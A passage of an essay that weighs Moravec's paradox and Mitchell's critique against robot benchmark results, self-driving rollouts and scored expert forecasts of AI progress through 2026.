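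Holson expected robots to do some of the bronze tasks within a month or two, and thought the hardest might take a year or a year and a half. Within about three months, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, he says in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He says he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. The company's robots had no force sensing, which he had thought they would need for the key and the peanut butter.

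Physical Intelligence's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), reports an average success rate of 52%, which is less impressive than the medal count. The robots failed almost half the time at things most adults can do whenever they like. However, the engineers were not trying to maximize the success rate. They took a model already trained on many other robot tasks and trained it further, using under nine hours of data for most of the new tasks, including about eight for the sock.

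They also gave the task training to an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from text and images but not from other robots. It never completed a task, and on average it got 9% of the way through, compared with 72% for the robot model. Knowing from the web what a sock is and practicing for eight hours were evidently not enough without earlier practice at other things. This is good evidence for the training-data explanation, at least for these tasks, although it comes from a company whose business depends on that explanation.

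Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and the results made him cut that estimate to at least six. He had picked the tasks because he knew that things that are easy for people are hard for robots, but he still overestimated how long they would take.

He did not conclude that the problem was nearly solved. He told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step toward handling such variety seems to take about ten times as much data. He also worried about safety, because a two-legged robot that starts to fall has to move quickly and forcefully to catch itself. He pointed to self-driving cars, where a working demonstration came many years before a product.

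For a second round of challenges, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson chose harder tasks, such as catching an egg, hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover. Some commenters had complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so one new task is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. Robots may take ten times as long as he did, which gives them 46 minutes for the duvet. He describes robots today as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Moravec's standard was a one-year-old, so on Holson's rough estimate robots have passed that standard in dexterity. But the new list tests Mitchell's claim less well than the old one, because several of the tasks are hard for people too. Holson slides a fried egg out of the pan intact only two times out of three.

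Newman is more skeptical about what anyone can learn from such videos. A company might show the one success in a hundred attempts, arrange the scene to avoid whatever the robot cannot handle, or edit the video to make the robot look faster. Physical Intelligence published its success rate, which answers part of this objection. But Newman wrote that, as of September 2026, progress in robots was still mostly visible in test facilities and demonstrations, and ordinary people could not try any robot for themselves as they can try ChatGPT.

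Some of the obstacles Newman lists concern intelligence. A robot has to pick out one object in a cluttered room, plan a job such as cooking a meal, and change the plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. It also needs to know facts about the particular household, such as where the supplies are. Newman thinks that LLMs are making great progress in planning and common sense, but that the physical world adds difficulties.

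Other obstacles are mechanical. A human hand has about two dozen ways to bend and roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can bend in as many ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but nobody has built sensors that small that survive heavy use, and no robot hand matches the human one overall. Physical Intelligence could not attempt the gold-medal laundry task, hanging an inside-out shirt, because its robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. A person wearing oven mitts would also do badly at this task, however intelligent they were. A robot's failure at a physical task is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, though it is hard to know in advance which obstacles are mechanical. For example, Holson thought the key task required a sense of touch, but it turned out to require more demonstrations.

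## What past forecasts got wrong, and in which direction

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". A year later Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. In 1967 Minsky thought that people would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. All three forecasts failed, and Mitchell cites them as examples of overconfidence.

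It is much harder to tell why these forecasts failed. A forecast about all human work is wrong if even one kind of work takes longer to automate than expected. Simon may have thought that seeing and walking were simple, as the diagnosis claim implies. But he may also have overestimated how far his early reasoning programs would take him or how quickly computers would improve, or he may have wanted to attract funding. Any of these could have led him to the same date. The evidence that Minsky underestimated ordinary abilities is slightly stronger, because he made his forecast at about the time of the block-stacking robot, from which he learned how complicated those abilities are. But the timing alone doesn't show how he arrived at his forecast.

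Mitchell gives a more specific example from 2015, when Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook aimed to beat people at "all of the primary human senses" within five to ten years, among which he counted vision, hearing, language and general cognition. Machines still make elementary visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, so his timeline was probably too short for at least one ability that people find effortless. But he was describing a company's goal, which is usually more hopeful than a forecast.

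A better test would ask the same people to forecast when AI will be able to do many different tasks. If they judge difficulty by human effort, their dates should be too early for tasks that people find easy and too late for tasks that people find hard. If they are simply overoptimistic about AI, their dates should be too early for both.

### Laundry first, mathematics last

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues came close to running this test in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In mid-2016 they surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when AI would manage each of 32 tasks and when it could take over certain jobs. At least 24 people answered for each task. The table gives the year by which respondents thought AI had a 50% chance of success.

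| Task | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | Not reached by 2022; speed still in doubt | Too early |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Unresolved | – |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km, on two legs | 2028 | Very probably within reach | Too late |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | Unresolved | – |
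| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Reached, judging by AI's harder results | Too late |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which ones to prove | 2059 | Proving reached; choosing unresolved | Too late for proving |

Laundry robots have improved quickly this year. In January, a reporter for heise online (2026) watched one that sometimes needed five tries to catch the corner of a garment, and thought human hands would be much faster. *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (Financial News, 2026) reports that by September another company had cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate. The American start-up Sunday then put its robot Memo into 20 homes it had never seen, where it folded 1,860 garments over several weeks. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*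 (周, 2026) reports, based on the company's figures, that Memo worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. None of these results shows a robot folding as fast as a store employee.

The running robot did better than the researchers expected. In April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record, according to the Associated Press (2026). It averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometers, and no human has ever run 5 kilometers that fast. But the robot also hit a barrier along the course and fell, and people had to stand it up again, as Scientific American (2026) reports.

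The Go question limits the machine to roughly 50,000 games, as many as a champion might play in a lifetime. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million, so it did not settle the question. In research mathematics, AI now proves theorems that top journals would gladly have published in 2016, but people chose the famous problems it has solved.

All four errors in the table are in the direction the diagnosis claim implies, if the race counts as a hard task. Running is easy for people, but beating the world's fastest runners is hard. The researchers expected robots to fold laundry six years before winning such a race, but robots won the race first. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still describes folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

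These six tasks are a small, unrepresentative sample, chosen because they illustrate the argument. Three of the four errors would also have occurred if the researchers had underestimated AI in general. Only the laundry forecast was too early, so the case that researchers misjudged which tasks are hard depends heavily on it.

The order of all 32 tasks is better evidence. The researchers gave their latest dates to research mathematics, the Putnam contest and writing a best-selling book. They expected robots to do the three physical tasks (laundry, the race and assembling any LEGO set) at least 20 years before a computer could match the best Putnam entrants. They also put surgeons about 26 years after truck drivers. Both jobs depend on perception and movement, but people need far longer to learn surgery. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a follow-up survey in 2019 produced a similar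 order. The median respondent gave laundry a 55% chance within ten years and the Putnam 5%, although only 16 people answered the laundry question and 27 the Putnam question.

This looks very much like a ranking by human effort, but it could instead reflect what neural networks did well at the time. In 2016 they were good at recognizing images and poor at mathematics, so someone who extrapolated from their recent successes would have produced much the same order without considering how hard anything is for people.

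Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 32 forecasts in February 2023, and his results are more favorable to the researchers. By his count, they had expected about nine of the tasks to be possible by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. Moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, and shuffling the dates among the tasks raised it to 0.31. He tried only one shuffle, but the researchers' sense of which tasks would come first seems to have been useful over those years.

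Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at robotics and playing games. The robotics result fits Mitchell's diagnosis, but the games result fits it less well because most people find it hard to beat professionals at a video game.

### Since 2022, mostly too slow

More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants also underestimated language models' scores on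 three tests. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

These forecasters were too pessimistic about AI, but not about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was. The Olympiad, arguably the hardest of the four AI tests for a person, surprised them most, as one would expect if they judged difficulty by human effort. But none of the four questions involved a robot or a task that a small child could do, so the tournament can support only the half of the diagnosis claim that explains why people are too pessimistic.

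Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, came to a similar conclusion about the following years in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), where he compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and formalized the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Marcus had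 called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd is unusual in explaining his own errors. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also guessed that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. He had been unsure that the faster progress of 2024 would continue, had misread how test scores rise as models improve, and had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Only the last of these mistakes is related, at least loosely, to human effort.

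At least one prominent forecast, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. It described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They were too optimistic about programming and research, which people find hard, so Mitchell's second fallacy cannot explain the error.

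### The missing backseat drivers

Mitchell opens her paper with forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2015 the Guardian predicted that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised that within a year over a million Teslas would be able to drive themselves. These forecasts may be an example of the fallacy, since most adults find driving easy enough to do while thinking about something else.

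Driverless cars arrived later than forecast, and they came as taxis. People still can't buy a car that can drive itself wherever they want to go. By September 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail one (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). California's data for September show 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

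Rare events probably explain much of the delay. Suppose a self-driving car makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 rides. A demonstration of ten rides would have no such mistake about 99% of the time, but a service with 51,000 rides a day would have about 51 a day. Someone who had seen only the demonstration could think the work was almost finished without believing that driving is simple. But this explanation overlaps with Mitchell's. Drivers use common sense when a mattress falls off a truck or a police officer waves them through a red light, and hardly notice that they are doing anything clever.

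Society also holds cars to a stricter standard than most software. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recalls that authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets in 2023 because they blocked traffic, got in the way of emergency crews and occasionally injured bystanders. Cost matters too, since Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks forecasters forget how long people take to adopt anything new. He points out that Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, reached Microsoft only in 2012, and that hardware spreads even more slowly.

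It is also unclear how many experts were overoptimistic. The LessWrong essay *self driving car bets* reports that nearly everyone its author asked thought a 50% chance of success by 2023 was too high, and that three people who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. These are one person's memories of private conversations, but if they are typical, the people who knew the task best did not underestimate it. The early dates came largely from journalists and executives, and executives who sell cars have a reason to promise self-driving ones soon, however hard they think the task is.

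### Forecasts for and against the paradox

Some people have used Moravec's paradox to make predictions. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members risked losing their jobs to machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. He was right about gardeners and cooks. Much later, a news story carried the opposite forecast, that robots would cut the number of American groundskeepers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Brooks attacked the story and noted that no robots were then doing the work.

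Pinker's forecast that receptionists' jobs were safe held for nearly three decades, but much of their work is conversation, which chatbots can now do. His forecast that machines would replace analysts and engineers has no date, so it is hard to score. Machines have become much better at analysis and engineering, yet Todd found no large effect on employment so far. A job can survive even when a machine can do its main task, because employers also care about trust, law and cost.

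Erdil made a more careful forecast in December 2024, based on his evolutionary account. He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management relatively early. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer. He considered some in-person jobs, such as teaching and pharmacy, less safe because they need little dexterity.

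Two years later, Erdil's order looks good. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and can finish software tasks that take a person a week, whereas robots are still learning to fold clothes. Software was fairly easy to place, because models could already program well in 2024. Mathematics was harder, since most AI researchers surveyed in the same month as his forecast expected the major open problems to remain unsolved for decades. It is too early to judge where he placed management. Erdil gave an order without dates, which may be all that can be predicted from the paradox. Moravec and Holson both knew about it, yet Moravec expected household robots far too early and Holson had to bring his estimate forward by years.

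Ng's one-second rule has proved more accurate than Mitchell might have expected. Waymo's cars constantly have to judge whether they are about to hit a pedestrian, which was one of Ng's examples. The best models also answer most easy questions. They still often fail at counting objects, but that can take a person more than a second. If Ng meant two or three years when he wrote "the near future" in 2016, the rule was too optimistic, but if he meant ten, it was fairly accurate.

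### Skeptics and dates

Nobody can score Mitchell's own expectations this way. In an online discussion of her paper, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, complained that skeptics such as Mitchell and Marcus made qualitative arguments but gave no models or quantified predictions. He said he could not tell whether they expected advanced AI later than people who had published numerical forecasts did. Another commenter replied that Mitchell sometimes spoke of a century or more.

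The complaint is fair, because her list of hard tasks implied that machines would be slow to learn conversation but gave no year, so she took less risk than the people she criticized. Skeptics can do better by giving dates, as Brooks did. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) graded forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that he had made three years earlier, with dates up to 2050. He made them to counter what he saw as hype, including the idea that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. By January 2026 he thought the forecasts had held up well, but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

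Surveys suggest that Moravec's paradox may have been familiar to AI researchers but doesn't seem to have had much influence on their forecasts. In 2016 and 2019, they expected AI to master laundry long before the Putnam math competition, and in 2024 most still thought it was decades away from solving major open problems in mathematics. These forecasts weaken another objection to Mitchell. The LessWrong post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts the paradox and its importance for the history of AI, but says modern machine-learning researchers had already absorbed the lesson.

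Since 2023 Mitchell has written mostly about whether LLMs understand what they produce. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), she and David Krakauer set out the arguments on both sides and suggested there may be several kinds of understanding, with different strengths. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on puzzles about sequences of letters. When they scrambled the alphabet, people still did well, but the models did much worse. Those models are now old. The experiment also tested whether machines can still do a task when it becomes unfamiliar, whereas her 2021 list was about what they could do at all.
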